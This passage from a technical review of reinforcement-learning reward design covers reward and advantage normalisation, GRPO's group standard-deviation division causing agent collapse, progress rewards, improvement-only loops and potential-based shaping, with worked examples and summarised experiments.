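Several studies found that normalising rewards helps. Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four PPO coding choices by training simulated robots to walk, using five random seeds and the best learning rate for each combination. On both tasks, only combinations with reward scaling reached the highest scores.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) found that reward scaling more than doubled the average reward on three of its simulated locomotion tasks. Replacing the running divisor with a constant worked equally well, which suggests that the benefit came from the size of the rewards rather than from adjusting the divisor during training.

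Hsu and colleagues suspect that scaling brings the rewards closer in size to the value network's initial outputs. In the tasks where scaling helped most, it also changed the distribution of the advantages most, even after advantage normalisation. Advantage normalisation can't correct a poor value estimate, so it doesn't remove every effect of scale. They did not test whether initialising the value network better would have had the same benefit.

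Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, come closer to testing this explanation. They used a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO and varied the number of value-network updates per round. Reward normalisation improved the results with 1 or 10 updates but made no significant difference with 100. They switched off advantage normalisation and the entropy bonus, so neither could have hidden or caused the effect. They conclude that normalisation helps when rewards are large and the value network can't learn them quickly enough.

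They also report a negligible effect in PPO, which seems to contradict the two studies from 2020. This may be because their value network's learning rate was 15 times higher than in Hsu and colleagues' experiments, with a similar number of updates per round. A network that learns faster benefits less from smaller rewards. No experiment has tested this explanation, and the set-ups also differed in other ways.

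These were mostly tasks in which a robot has to keep moving, so they provide little evidence about reaching a goal. In *Shortest-Path Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Reward Tasks*, Sohn, Lee and colleagues (2021) used a more relevant set of tasks called Fetch, in which a simulated robot arm reaches for a target or moves an object to one. They found that reward normalisation was particularly effective there for every algorithm they tried, but left the reason to future work. If normalisation generally made agents stop short of a goal, we would expect it to hurt performance on these tasks.

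*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) provides direct evidence that badly scaled rewards can prevent learning. Luo multiplied all the rewards in Catch, a small game about catching a falling ball, by constants from 0.001 to 1,000. Perfect play scores 1. A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, learned the game almost perfectly with the original rewards, but scored close to 0 when they were multiplied by 0.001 and only 0.002 when they were multiplied by 1,000. PopArt, which normalises the value network's prediction targets, raised the score with the largest rewards to 0.996 but did not help with the smallest.

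The entropy bonus could explain the failure at the small scale. Luo's version of A2C used an entropy weight of 0.01. Catching the ball instead of missing it changes the reward by 2, or by 0.002 after the multiplication. At that entropy weight, an advantage gap of 0.002 between two actions would give the better one a probability of only 0.55. Luo did not vary the entropy weight in this test, so this explanation is a guess. The experiment also used sparse rewards and a constant multiplier, so it did not test distance rewards or a running divisor.

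Results are mixed for another kind of problem, in which an agent adjusts a setting of a search algorithm while the algorithm runs. In *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), the agent learned by deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. Dividing the rewards by the problem size worked well for sizes 50 and 100 but poorly for larger problems. A follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), found that shifting the rewards worked and that also dividing them brought no clear advantage.

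None of these experiments shows that running reward normalisation makes an agent stall near its goal. Testing this would require training the same goal-reaching agent with a running divisor, a constant divisor and no divisor, then comparing where its episodes end. Maia's thesis doesn't test this because its experiment removed advantage normalisation, not reward normalisation. The mechanisms above are real, and Luo's test shows that reward scale can decide whether an agent learns, but it is unclear how often the mechanisms or the scale explain a stall in practice.

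### Checking the divisor and changing it

The first check is to log the divisor throughout training. In Stable-Baselines3, it is the square root of `ret_rms.var`, and in Gymnasium the square root of `return_rms.var`. Two other useful quantities to log are how often the reward on arrival reaches the clipping limit and the standard deviation of the advantages before they are normalised. Success rates and original rewards are better measures of progress than normalised returns, which can change without any change in behaviour. Stable-Baselines3 returns the original rewards through `get_original_reward`.

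| What the logs show | What it suggests | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Large divisor, entropy bonus on, advantage normalisation off | The entropy bonus may outweigh the reward | Divide the entropy weight by the divisor |
| The reward on arrival often reaches the clip | Finishing counts for less than the designer intended | Raise the clip, or lower an oversized bonus |
| The divisor is still changing quickly when progress stops | Value estimates may lag behind | Retrain with a constant divisor |
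| Very different divisors when each task runs alone | One task may drown out another | Use a separate divisor for each task |
| Steady divisor, no clipping, advantage normalisation on | Normalisation is an unlikely cause | Return to the reward and the obstacles |

The easiest experiment is often to lower the entropy weight. In the corridor with a divisor of 485, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.00002 restores the original balance between the reward and the entropy bonus. If the agent then walks to the goal, the bonus was probably too strong for the shrunken rewards.

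A more general test is to retrain with a constant divisor, starting with the value from the stalled run. If the agent now finishes, the drift probably caused the stall. If it still stalls, constants ten times smaller and ten times larger are worth trying. If the agent finishes at only one of these scales, that would mean the size of the rewards matters, while the same stall at every scale suggests another cause. Each version needs several seeds, and each run should start from scratch, because a value network trained with one divisor gives wrong estimates under another.

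In Stable-Baselines3, freezing the divisor with `training=False` also freezes the statistics that normalise the agent's observations. To change only the rewards, one can set `norm_reward=False` and have the environment's reward code divide by the constant instead. In Gymnasium, the reward wrapper's `update_running_mean` switch affects only the reward statistics.

A run that resumes from a saved policy also needs to load the saved normalisation statistics. According to Gymnasium's documentation, a newly created wrapper will not scale rewards correctly. In the more realistic corridor example, the divisor had reached about 390. A new wrapper would receive rewards only from an agent that walks to 0.3 m and hovers, so its divisor would settle at about 90. Normalised rewards would then be more than four times as large as those the value network was trained on.

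Hafner and colleagues instead divide by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns, smoothed over time, and only when the smoothed range is greater than 1. This never enlarges small returns, so it prevents the problem with rare rewards. It would not prevent the shrinking in the corridor, where returns range over hundreds of points. When Sullivan and colleagues added a version of this method to PPO, it slightly improved performance on Atari games without reward clipping and slightly worsened it with clipping.

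If clipping is the problem, the clipping limit has to be higher than the final reward divided by the smallest divisor in the log. A bonus of 100 with a divisor of 2 needs a limit above 50. The value network has difficulty learning such a large reward, so it is better to check first whether the task needs a bonus of 100.

Another option is to add the bonus after normalisation, so that the wrapper neither divides nor clips it. The bonus then has to be large enough relative to the normalised rewards. With the reward e^(−d) and a divisor of 5.1, hovering at 0.3 m is worth about 14.5, and the bonus has to be above 14.4. If the divisor later falls to 2, hovering is worth 37 and the same bonus is too small, so the divisor should be constant before anyone chooses the size of the bonus.

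## Checking what normalisation within a batch or group does to failed attempts

Running reward normalisation uses statistics from the whole of training. Two other methods rescale the signal using only the agent's latest attempts, which can cause the opposite problem. When all of those attempts have failed, dividing by their small spread enlarges the tiny differences between them, so a slightly better failure counts almost as much as a success.

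### How the two methods work

Advantage normalisation subtracts the mean from the advantages in a PPO batch, then divides them by their standard deviation. Some versions do this separately for each minibatch, the portion of the data used for one update. Suppose a minibatch contains 256 actions, of which 255 have an advantage of 0 and one has a positive advantage. The normalised advantage of that one action is about 16, whether the original was 1 or 0.001.

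Group normalisation is part of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method widely used to train language-model agents. GRPO has no value network. The model attempts the same task several times, and the code compares the attempts with each other. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, a comparison of training techniques for language models, give the formula as

score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

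Training then makes the actions in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely.

With a purely sparse reward, every attempt in a group of failures gets a reward of 0. The normalised scores are then all 0 too, so the model learns nothing from the group. Such groups can be common. *TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained models to solve maths problems with less text, and early in training more than half the groups contained no correct answer. A small reward for getting close looks like a natural remedy, because it gives failed attempts different scores.

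### Two groups of four attempts

The table shows two groups of four attempts. A success earns 1, and a failed attempt earns a small reward for closeness.

| Group | Rewards | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| All four fail | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| One succeeds | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 1.00 | −0.63, −0.58, −0.52, 1.73 |

In the first group, the standard deviation is only 0.022, so the best failure scores 1.34, not far below the 1.73 that the success scores in the second group. In the second group, the success has a much larger reward than the three failures, so the failures get nearly the same score. After normalisation, the gap between rewards of 0.10 and 0.14 is 17 times as large in the first group as in the second.

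The first group also affects training about as strongly as the second, because the squared scores add up to 4 in both. Bian and colleagues show that for rewards of 0 and 1 this sum always equals the number of attempts. The same is true for any rewards that are not all equal.

A smaller closeness reward does not help. If the four failed attempts earn 0.0010, 0.0012, 0.0014 and 0.0016, their standard deviation is also 100 times smaller, so the normalised scores stay the same. A larger goal bonus does not help either, because no attempt in the group received it. The model can therefore keep learning to copy the failed attempt that ended closest, even when finishing would earn far more than hovering.

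### When the closest failure is a dead end

Copying the closest failure is useful if getting closer means making progress. In the open corridor, an attempt that ends 2 m from the goal has done better than one that ends 5 m away, and learning from it should bring the first success sooner.

The U-shaped wall is different because normalisation can heavily penalise an attempt that starts the detour but runs out of time. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, and a failed attempt loses 0.01 per metre of straight-line distance left at the end. Three attempts stop at the closed end, 1 m from the goal. The fourth walks back to the opening, 3 m from the goal, and runs out of time there. The rewards are −0.01 three times and −0.03 once, so the fourth attempt's normalised score is −1.73. If it had completed the detour, it would have scored +1.73.

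Normalisation therefore penalises an unfinished detour as much as it rewards a finished one, although the designer weighted success about 50 times as heavily as the extra 2 m. In groups like this, training discourages detours unless at least half of them succeed. If the code subtracted the mean but did not divide, the scores would be −0.015 and +0.758, and training would encourage detours even if only about 2 percent of them succeeded.

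### Language-model agents that stopped doing their tasks

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), which covers 74 preregistered training runs, provides the most detailed evidence on groups where every attempt fails. The main experiments used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. The agents were Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and each group had four attempts.

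The reward was 10 for a success and 0 for a failure. At each step the model also predicted some features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and the code rated the prediction from 0 to 1. The model received 0.1 times the change in this rating since the previous step. Over an episode the changes largely cancel, so the total from predictions cannot exceed 0.1, which seems negligible next to 10.

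The algebra shows why it isn't. In a group where every attempt fails, let sᵢ be the total change in attempt i's rating and λ the coefficient, here 0.1. Leaving out other penalties, the score is

(λsᵢ − λ × mean of s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (sᵢ − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

The coefficient λ cancels if the prediction reward varies much more than the penalty for invalid actions and λ is large enough that the tiny constant added to the divisor to prevent division by zero has little effect. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, Wang found that the largest advantages in groups where every attempt failed were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and the final success rates were 1, 0 and 1 percent. These advantages are larger than in the groups of four above because the code pooled the rewards of single steps, up to 200 per group, instead of using one total per attempt.

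The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 34.4 percent at step 25 of training, began to decline around step 45 and was zero by step 85. By the end, its predictions were perfect and its episodes ran to the time limit. In a replay of the smallest model after its collapse, the agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model, and repeated its previous action 93 percent of the time instead of 21 percent. An agent that stays in one place can easily predict what it will see next.

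The process reinforces itself because fewer successes mean more all-fail groups, in which the attempts differ only in their prediction reward. In both runs where Wang tracked the share of all-fail groups, it reached 100 percent as the success rate fell to zero. Groups of 8 and 16 attempts did not prevent the collapse.

### What stopped the collapse

The table compares versions of the 4-billion-parameter model. The training figure averages the last six evaluations of 32 games each. The test figure comes from 140 games with the final model and is better for comparing versions.

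| Version | Success in training evaluations | Success in 140-game test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward, standard GRPO | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |

Removing the division was enough to prevent the collapse. The prediction reward then did no clear harm, but it didn't help either. Two more runs of standard GRPO scored 40.7 and 48.6 percent in the test, so differences of a few points mean little.

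Dropping all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, but it discarded between 23 and 77 percent of the samples in each update. Wang calls this a partial rescue, since the model finished about 10 points below standard GRPO in the training evaluations. In the larger test the gap was only about 2 points, so it is unclear how much dropping these groups hurts performance.

The same prediction reward caused a collapse in another method that divides by the spread within each group, but not in PPO with a value network, a group method that subtracts a mean without dividing, or a method that normalises over the whole batch. Each method was run only once, but together the results suggest that the risk comes from dividing by the spread of a small group, and that ordinary PPO is less exposed to it.

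The effect occurs even without complete failure if the task rewards in a group differ less than the small extra rewards do. Wang also trained agents on simulated online shopping, where the final reward is a graded score and groups in which every attempt fails completely do not form. On the easier version, adding the prediction reward cut success from 60.4 to 1.0 percent, and removing the division brought it back to 59.4 percent.

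A control run replaced the prediction reward with random numbers that varied by the same amount. Success ended at 23.4 percent, about half the usual rate, but never fell to zero. Amplified noise alone was therefore harmful, but the complete collapse seems to have required a reward the model could learn to raise.

Wang's reward was for predicting observations, so applying these results to distance rewards is an inference. The cancellation carries over, because the algebra doesn't depend on what the small reward measures. The collapse may not carry over, because staying still makes observations predictable and success impossible, whereas moving closer to a goal usually makes success more likely. A distance reward seems most likely to cause a similar collapse when the closest reachable spot is a dead end. Switching from a closeness reward to a progress reward would not prevent the cancellation,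 since Wang's reward was already based on changes between steps.

### Sparse rewards that need normalisation

Turning normalisation off can also stop an agent from learning at all. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained PPO agents on DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Some agents received only the task reward. Others also received a reward based on three artificial needs that grew at every step, gaining reward when the needs fell and losing it when the needs rose. Seeing a new view, picking up an object, and opening or closing the door each relieved one of the needs.

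The table shows how many of 20 runs solved the task, with and without advantage normalisation in each minibatch.

| Reward | With normalisation | Without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 | 0 |
| Task reward plus slowly growing needs | 20 | 20 |
| Task reward plus faster-growing needs | 11 | 20 |

With the task reward alone, about half the runs succeeded with normalisation and none did without it. Metoyer had not planned this comparison, but a gap of 11 to 0 is hard to attribute to chance. A plausible reason is that a rare success produces a few advantages that differ from the rest, and normalisation enlarges them however small they are. Without normalisation, PPO's entropy bonus may outweigh them. Metoyer did not vary the entropy weight, so this remains a guess.

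The last row shows the opposite effect. With normalisation, the other 9 agents kept picking up the key and dropping it again to relieve one need, and none did so without normalisation. They got stuck on these small, frequent rewards even though they could earn more by reaching the goal. Metoyer proves that an episode without success can earn at most 0.75, and on all 200 layouts checked, some route to the goal earned more than that.

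This is close to the comparison missing from Maia's thesis, which would have tested an extra reward with and without advantage normalisation. The extra reward here, though, was for relieving needs instead of approaching a goal. The result depended on the task. In a second grid world, agents with normalisation repeated key pick-ups early in training, but almost all later stopped, and every run solved the task.

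Turning normalisation off also does not stop agents from exploiting a real loophole in the reward. When Metoyer gave a fixed bonus for every pick-up, all 20 agents trained without normalisation exploited it. Metoyer generally advises against turning normalisation off. That seems right for a purely sparse reward, but if the reward has many small parts, it is worth training agents both with and without normalisation.

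### Changing the divisor

In GRPO, one can keep the comparison within a group and change only the divisor. The table combines the two groups of four into one batch and shows the scores with three different divisors. All three versions subtract the group's own mean.

| Reward | Group standard deviation | No division | Batch standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (all fail) | −1.34 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
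| 0.12 (all fail) | −0.45 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 0.14 (all fail) | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.16 (all fail) | 1.34 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 (one succeeds) | −0.63 | −0.24 | −0.83 |
| 0.12 (one succeeds) | −0.58 | −0.22 | −0.76 |
| 0.14 (one succeeds) | −0.52 | −0.20 | −0.69 |
| 1.00 (one succeeds) | 1.73 | 0.66 | 2.28 |

With either alternative, the success counts about 22 times as much as the best attempt in the all-fail group, instead of 1.3 times. Dividing by the batch standard deviation only helps if the batch contains some successes. Otherwise that standard deviation is small too, and the failures again get full-sized scores. Leaving out the division avoids this, but the absolute size of the rewards then matters again, for example relative to the penalty GRPO often includes for moving too far from the original model.

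Liu and colleagues tested these normalisation choices on maths problems, with eight answers per problem. On easy problems, the model soon gave nearly identical results, so the standard deviation of the rewards fell, and training was more stable without dividing by it. On hard problems, the rewards stayed more varied, and removing the division made little difference. Combining the group mean with the batch standard deviation worked better than using the group's standard deviation at both model sizes they tried.

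Bian and colleagues chose the same combination because their rewards were sparse. They cut off long answers during training, so a group of 16 often contained only one or two correct ones. With the group standard deviation, the largest advantage was 3.75, and accuracy on one set of competition problems fell below 5 percent partway through training. With the batch standard deviation, the largest advantage was 1.88 and accuracy stayed above 10 percent.

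With graded rewards, some designers don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) left out this step in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, where they rated answers to writing and advice requests on a scale from 0 to 1. All four of their models improved, but this doesn't show whether leaving out the division helped.

All of these experiments were on text answers, so they support the arithmetic better than they predict what a navigation agent will do.

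### A distance reward with a cap on failures

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *GTAGym*, used GRPO with a distance reward to train a language model to walk to destinations in a simulated city. The tasks come from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The model sees screenshots and presses keys, and it attempts each training task eight times. It receives a single reward at the end:

R = S + 0.3(1 − S)P − 0.1 (the last term only if the attempt took more than 100 rounds)

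S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. P is the fraction by which the attempt shortened the distance to the goal, between 0 and 1. On a 100 m route, an attempt that fails 10 m from the goal has P = 0.9 and gets a reward of 0.27, or 0.17 if it was slow. A success gets 1, or 0.9 if it was slow.

This design avoids several causes of stalling. Waiting near the goal earns nothing extra, because only the final position counts. A failure can earn at most 0.3, and every success earns at least 0.6 more than any failure. The code also uses a path search to measure walkable distance, so stopping behind a wall doesn't count as progress.

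However, the cap has no effect on scores in an all-fail group if the code divides by the group standard deviation, as GRPO normally does. Suppose eight attempts on the 100 m route end 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 m from the goal. Their rewards range from 0.285 to 0.264, and their scores from 1.53 to −1.53. Lowering the cap from 0.3 to 0.03 would leave the scores unchanged.

The division also distorts groups in which every attempt succeeds. If seven attempts are fast and earn 1 while the eighth is slow and earns 0.9, the slow one scores −2.65, the same as if it had failed and earned 0.

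After training, the model's success rate on walking tasks it had not trained on rose from 54.2 to 72.9 percent, averaged over three seeds. On 100 tasks in the original game, it rose from 15 to 23 percent. When something blocked its way, the untrained model often repeated actions that had no effect, while the trained one was better at switching to another approach. Chen and colleagues' results show that a distance reward and GRPO can work together, but they reflect the training as a whole and don't isolate the contribution of the distance term.

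### Checking a stalled run

For a run that uses group normalisation, it helps to log the share of groups without a success, the standard deviation of each group's rewards before the division, and the largest normalised score in an all-fail group. If most groups contain no success and the closest failures score about as high as successes do in other groups, the division may be contributing to the stall. One can also recompute the scores for a recorded batch with each divisor to see, without retraining, which attempts the model is learning to copy.

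Wang's rule predicts a collapse when the policy has become less random, its predictions are at least 95 percent accurate, and episodes last at least 95 percent of the time limit. In its test, the rule flagged all three collapses between 13 and 73 training steps ahead, with at most one false alarm among 11 healthy runs. For a distance reward, the equivalent of accurate predictions might be final distances that hardly vary between attempts, but nobody seems to have tested this.

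The next step is to retrain without the division, starting from scratch or from a checkpoint saved before the decline. Changing the setting on a model that has already collapsed is not a fair test. When Wang removed the division from a collapsed model, the oversized advantages disappeared, but success stayed at zero in all 11 evaluations over the next 50 training steps. Every attempt was failing and every prediction was correct, so the model had almost nothing left to learn from.

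## Replacing closeness rewards with progress rewards

A closeness reward can make an agent hover near the goal because the agent keeps receiving the reward without moving. A progress reward depends on the change in distance, so the agent receives nothing for standing still, and a step away from the goal subtracts as much reward as an equal step towards it adds.

The table shows the total undiscounted reward the corridor agent could earn over the next 100 steps, starting 0.3 m from the goal. The improvement-only reward is a progress reward with every negative value replaced by 0. The new-best reward counts only progress beyond the closest point the agent has reached so far in the episode.

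| Reward | Stand still | Step back and forth | Finish at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness, e^(−d) | 74.1 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Progress | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Improvement only | 0 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| New best only | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Over the whole walk, the progress reward adds up to 9.8, because the distance falls from 10 m to 0.2 m. An agent that stops at 0.3 m has already collected 9.7, so finishing adds only 0.1. If the last step carries a 2 percent risk of a crash with a penalty of 10, the expected loss of 0.2 is larger than that gain, and the agent does better by staying where it is.

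A goal bonus is therefore still useful, but it can be much smaller. With the closeness reward e^(−d), the bonus had to exceed 73.3 to outweigh the reward the agent could collect by hovering. A progress reward gives nothing for hovering, so the bonus only has to outweigh the reward the agent expects to lose on the final approach. In the example with the 2 percent risk, anything above about 0.1 is enough.

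The progress reward also removes the incentive to crash early. With the reward −d, the agent did better by crashing at the start than by walking to the goal. With the progress reward, crashing at the start earns 0 and walking to the goal earns a discounted total of 6.3. Where there are obstacles, though, the reward must still use geodesic distance.

### Why rewarding only improvement leads to loops

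Designers sometimes leave out the penalty for moving away so that the agent can explore or take a detour more freely. The best-known failure of this approach is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 m. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their explanation that "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

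If the agent is rewarded for every metre it gains towards the goal but not penalised for moving away, it can collect reward by riding in circles. When the goal is far away, each lap of a circle with a radius of 20 m brings the bicycle about 40 m closer and then takes it the same distance away again. The agent is rewarded for about 40 m on every lap, even though it makes no net progress.

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Every move between positions gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so going forward and back gains 1. Without discounting or a time limit, an agent can collect more than 100 this way and has no reason to finish. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move back, the round trip totals −2, as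 it did before the bonus was added.

In the corridor, an agent that steps back and forth next to the goal under the improvement-only reward earns a discounted return of about 5.0 when γ = 0.99, so the bonus for finishing must be more than 4.9 to make finishing the better option. The required bonus grows with the agent's step length and with the discount factor, and is about 50 at γ = 0.999.

Other reward terms can make such a loop reduce the total reward, as they do for Hao's robot arm. The arm moves at most 0.05 m per step, so moving back and forth earns at most 0.025 per step on average from the improvement-only term. The step penalty alone is 0.05, which outweighs that gain, and reaching the goal earns a bonus of 5.

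The improvement-only term also made little difference. With obstacles of the size used in training, the arm reached its goal without a collision in 94.3 percent of episodes with the term and 93.7 percent without it, averaged over 30 seeds. With the largest obstacles, the rates were 89.4 and 88.3 percent. The effect was probably small because the distance penalty already encouraged the arm to approach the goal at every step.

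### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward when the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping failures to rewards that do not have this form. They also proved that no other form can guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved unless the designer knows more about the task.

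To see why the guarantee holds, one can add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting each as usual:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This is called a telescoping sum. For an episode of T steps, the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

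The agent's choices do not affect Φ(s₀), because s₀ is the state it starts in. If the designer also sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode really ends, the first term disappears. Every route to an ending then receives the same extra total, −Φ(s₀), so the extra reward cannot make one route better than another. A loop that returns to its starting state s after L steps receives (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is close to 0 for a short loop.

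Klassen's slides prove the same result from the value of single actions. The shaped value of an action equals its original value minus the potential of the current state. Suppose stepping forward is worth 0.50, stepping back is worth 0.48, and the state has a potential of 0.30. With shaping, the two actions are worth 0.20 and 0.18, so forward is still better by 0.02. This relation holds for any policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

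The calculation also suggests setting Φ(s) to the best return the agent could get from s, so that the agent only has to look one step ahead. For example, if a sparse reward of 1 is worth 0.500 from the agent's position in the corridor, it is worth 0.505 from the next position forward and 0.495 from the one behind. With these values as potentials, a step forward earns 0.99 × 0.505 − 0.500, or about 0, and a step back earns about −0.01, so the agent learns immediately that going back is a mistake.

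Nobody knows these values before training, but a rough estimate can replace them. Ng and colleagues tested one in a grid world where each step gave a reward of −1 and moves went in the intended direction about 80 percent of the time. They estimated the number of steps left by dividing the number of cells to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

### What the guarantee leaves open

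The guarantee applies to an episode's total discounted reward. PPO, however, learns from individual rewards, short sequences of rewards and a value network that is inaccurate at first, and shaping changes all of these. Khabibullaev and Dandekar distinguish three effects: a small reward at every step, a large reward when an episode ends, and a shift in both when the designer adds a constant to the potential.

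The table shows them in the corridor with γ = 0.99 for the ordinary progress reward and for two potentials that differ only by a constant of 10. Both potentials are 0 when the episode ends.

| Event | Progress reward | Φ = −d | Φ = 10 − d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step forward from the start | 0.1 | 0.199 | 0.099 |
| Stand still at the start | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stand still 0.3 m from the goal | 0 | 0.003 | −0.097 |
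| Take the last step to the goal | 0.1 | 0.3 | −9.7 |
| Crash at the start | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Walk to the goal (discounted total) | 6.3 | 10 | 0 |

**The reward at every step.** One can split the shaping reward into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

With Φ = −d, the part in square brackets is the ordinary progress reward. The rest is 0.01 times the distance to the goal, which is positive even if the agent stands still and largest when the agent is far away.

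This makes undiscounted training logs misleading. An agent that stands at the start for 500 steps collects a shaping total of 50, while one that walks to the goal collects about 15. With discounting, the totals are 9.9 for standing still and 10 for walking to the goal. A designer who sees only the undiscounted totals could conclude that the reward favours standing still, so the log should also include the discounted total and the task reward.

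By the same formula, an ordinary progress reward is not exactly potential-based when γ is below 1. It equals the shaping reward for Φ = −d minus a small penalty of 0.01d at each step before the last. The agent therefore has a mild preference for getting close early. This preference is harmless in most reaching tasks, and it gives the agent some reason to finish even without a bonus.

Setting the potential to 0 whenever an episode ends means that shaping rewards a crash in the same way as a success. With Φ = −d, crashing at the start earns 10 at once, while a step towards the goal earns 0.199. Walking to the goal also earns 10 in total, so shaping gives the agent no reason to prefer finishing over crashing. The task reward must provide that reason, through a goal bonus or a crash penalty. Before the agent has found the goal, the immediate 10 for crashing may be the more noticeable signal.

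A time-out does not count as an ending here, so the last state keeps its potential, but discounting makes the leftover small. It is less than 0.07 after 500 steps at the start of the corridor.

Adding a constant c to the potential subtracts c(1 − γ) from the reward for every ordinary step and c from the reward for the final one. With Φ = 10 − d, standing still no longer earns anything and crashing at the start earns 0. But the last step to the goal loses 9.7, which leaves only 0.3 of a goal bonus of 10. The best policy doesn't change, because every finished episode loses the same amount. With an untrained value network that predicts values near 0, though, reaching the goal barely stands out from any other step.

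All three effects should fade once the value network has caught up. If V is the correct value without shaping, the correct value with shaping is V − Φ. The one-step estimate of the advantage is then

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The potentials cancel, so a fully trained value network gives the same advantages with or without shaping. Shaping in effect changes the value network's initial estimates, and a poor potential makes them worse. Khabibullaev and Dandekar add that the potentials cancel only approximately under running reward normalisation.

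### Testing shaping in 160 training runs

Khabibullaev and Dandekar then measured these effects with PPO on two tasks from MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds. The agent has 324 steps to get from one corner of a 9-by-9 grid to the opposite corner, through a single opening in a line of obstacles. The obstacles are walls in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into the lava ends the episode. The layout changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a square of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells. Reaching the goal earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on how quickly the agent gets there.

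Each combination of task, view and reward had 10 runs of 3 million steps. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by the starting distance, so it began at −1. All runs used running reward normalisation and no entropy bonus. The table shows the success rate averaged over all of training.

| Task and view | Task reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Improvement only |
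|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 by 7 | 56% | 45% | 84% | 0% |
| LavaCrossing, 5 by 5 | 44% | 45% | 79% | Not tested |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 by 7 | 89% | 90% | 88% | 0% |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 by 5 | 94% | 82% | 65% | Not tested |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one with both views. It also beat the task reward alone, although that result was only just significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential was no better than the task reward alone.

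The difference seems to come from whether the agent finds the opening. With the task reward alone and the larger view, the agent had not crossed the lava line in 88 percent of time-outs. It ran out of time on the near side in 23.1 percent of all episodes with the straight-line potential and 6.1 percent with the shortest-path potential. On SimpleCrossing, the unshaped agent already did well, so shaping had little to improve. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential significantly slowed learning there.

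The smaller view did not make shaping more useful, possibly because two effects cancelled out. The potential carries information about the whole map, which should help more when the agent sees less of it. But the value network also has to learn V − Φ from what the agent sees, and this becomes harder as the view shrinks.

**Loops with the improvement-only reward.** None of the 20 runs with this reward learned either task. The greedy policy looped in almost every episode. Moving to a neighbouring cell and back takes six actions, because the agent has to turn around twice, and earns up to 0.118. Repeated indefinitely with γ = 0.99, this loop is worth up to about 2.0, while the task reward is never more than 1.

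With the improvement-only reward, the agents collected 11.0 to 11.5 in extra reward in each episode that timed out. With the same straight-line distances in potential-based form, they collected 2.05 to 2.50. This is convincing evidence against the improvement-only reward, but not against the ordinary progress reward, which penalises retreating and was not tested.

**Deaths early in training.** Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns about 0.5 from the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that this would cause more deaths while the policy was still nearly random. The table shows the share of training episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

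| View | Task reward only | Shortest-path potential | Straight-line potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 22.5% | 28.9% | 53.3% |
| 5 by 5 | 18.7% | 43.0% | 58.2% |

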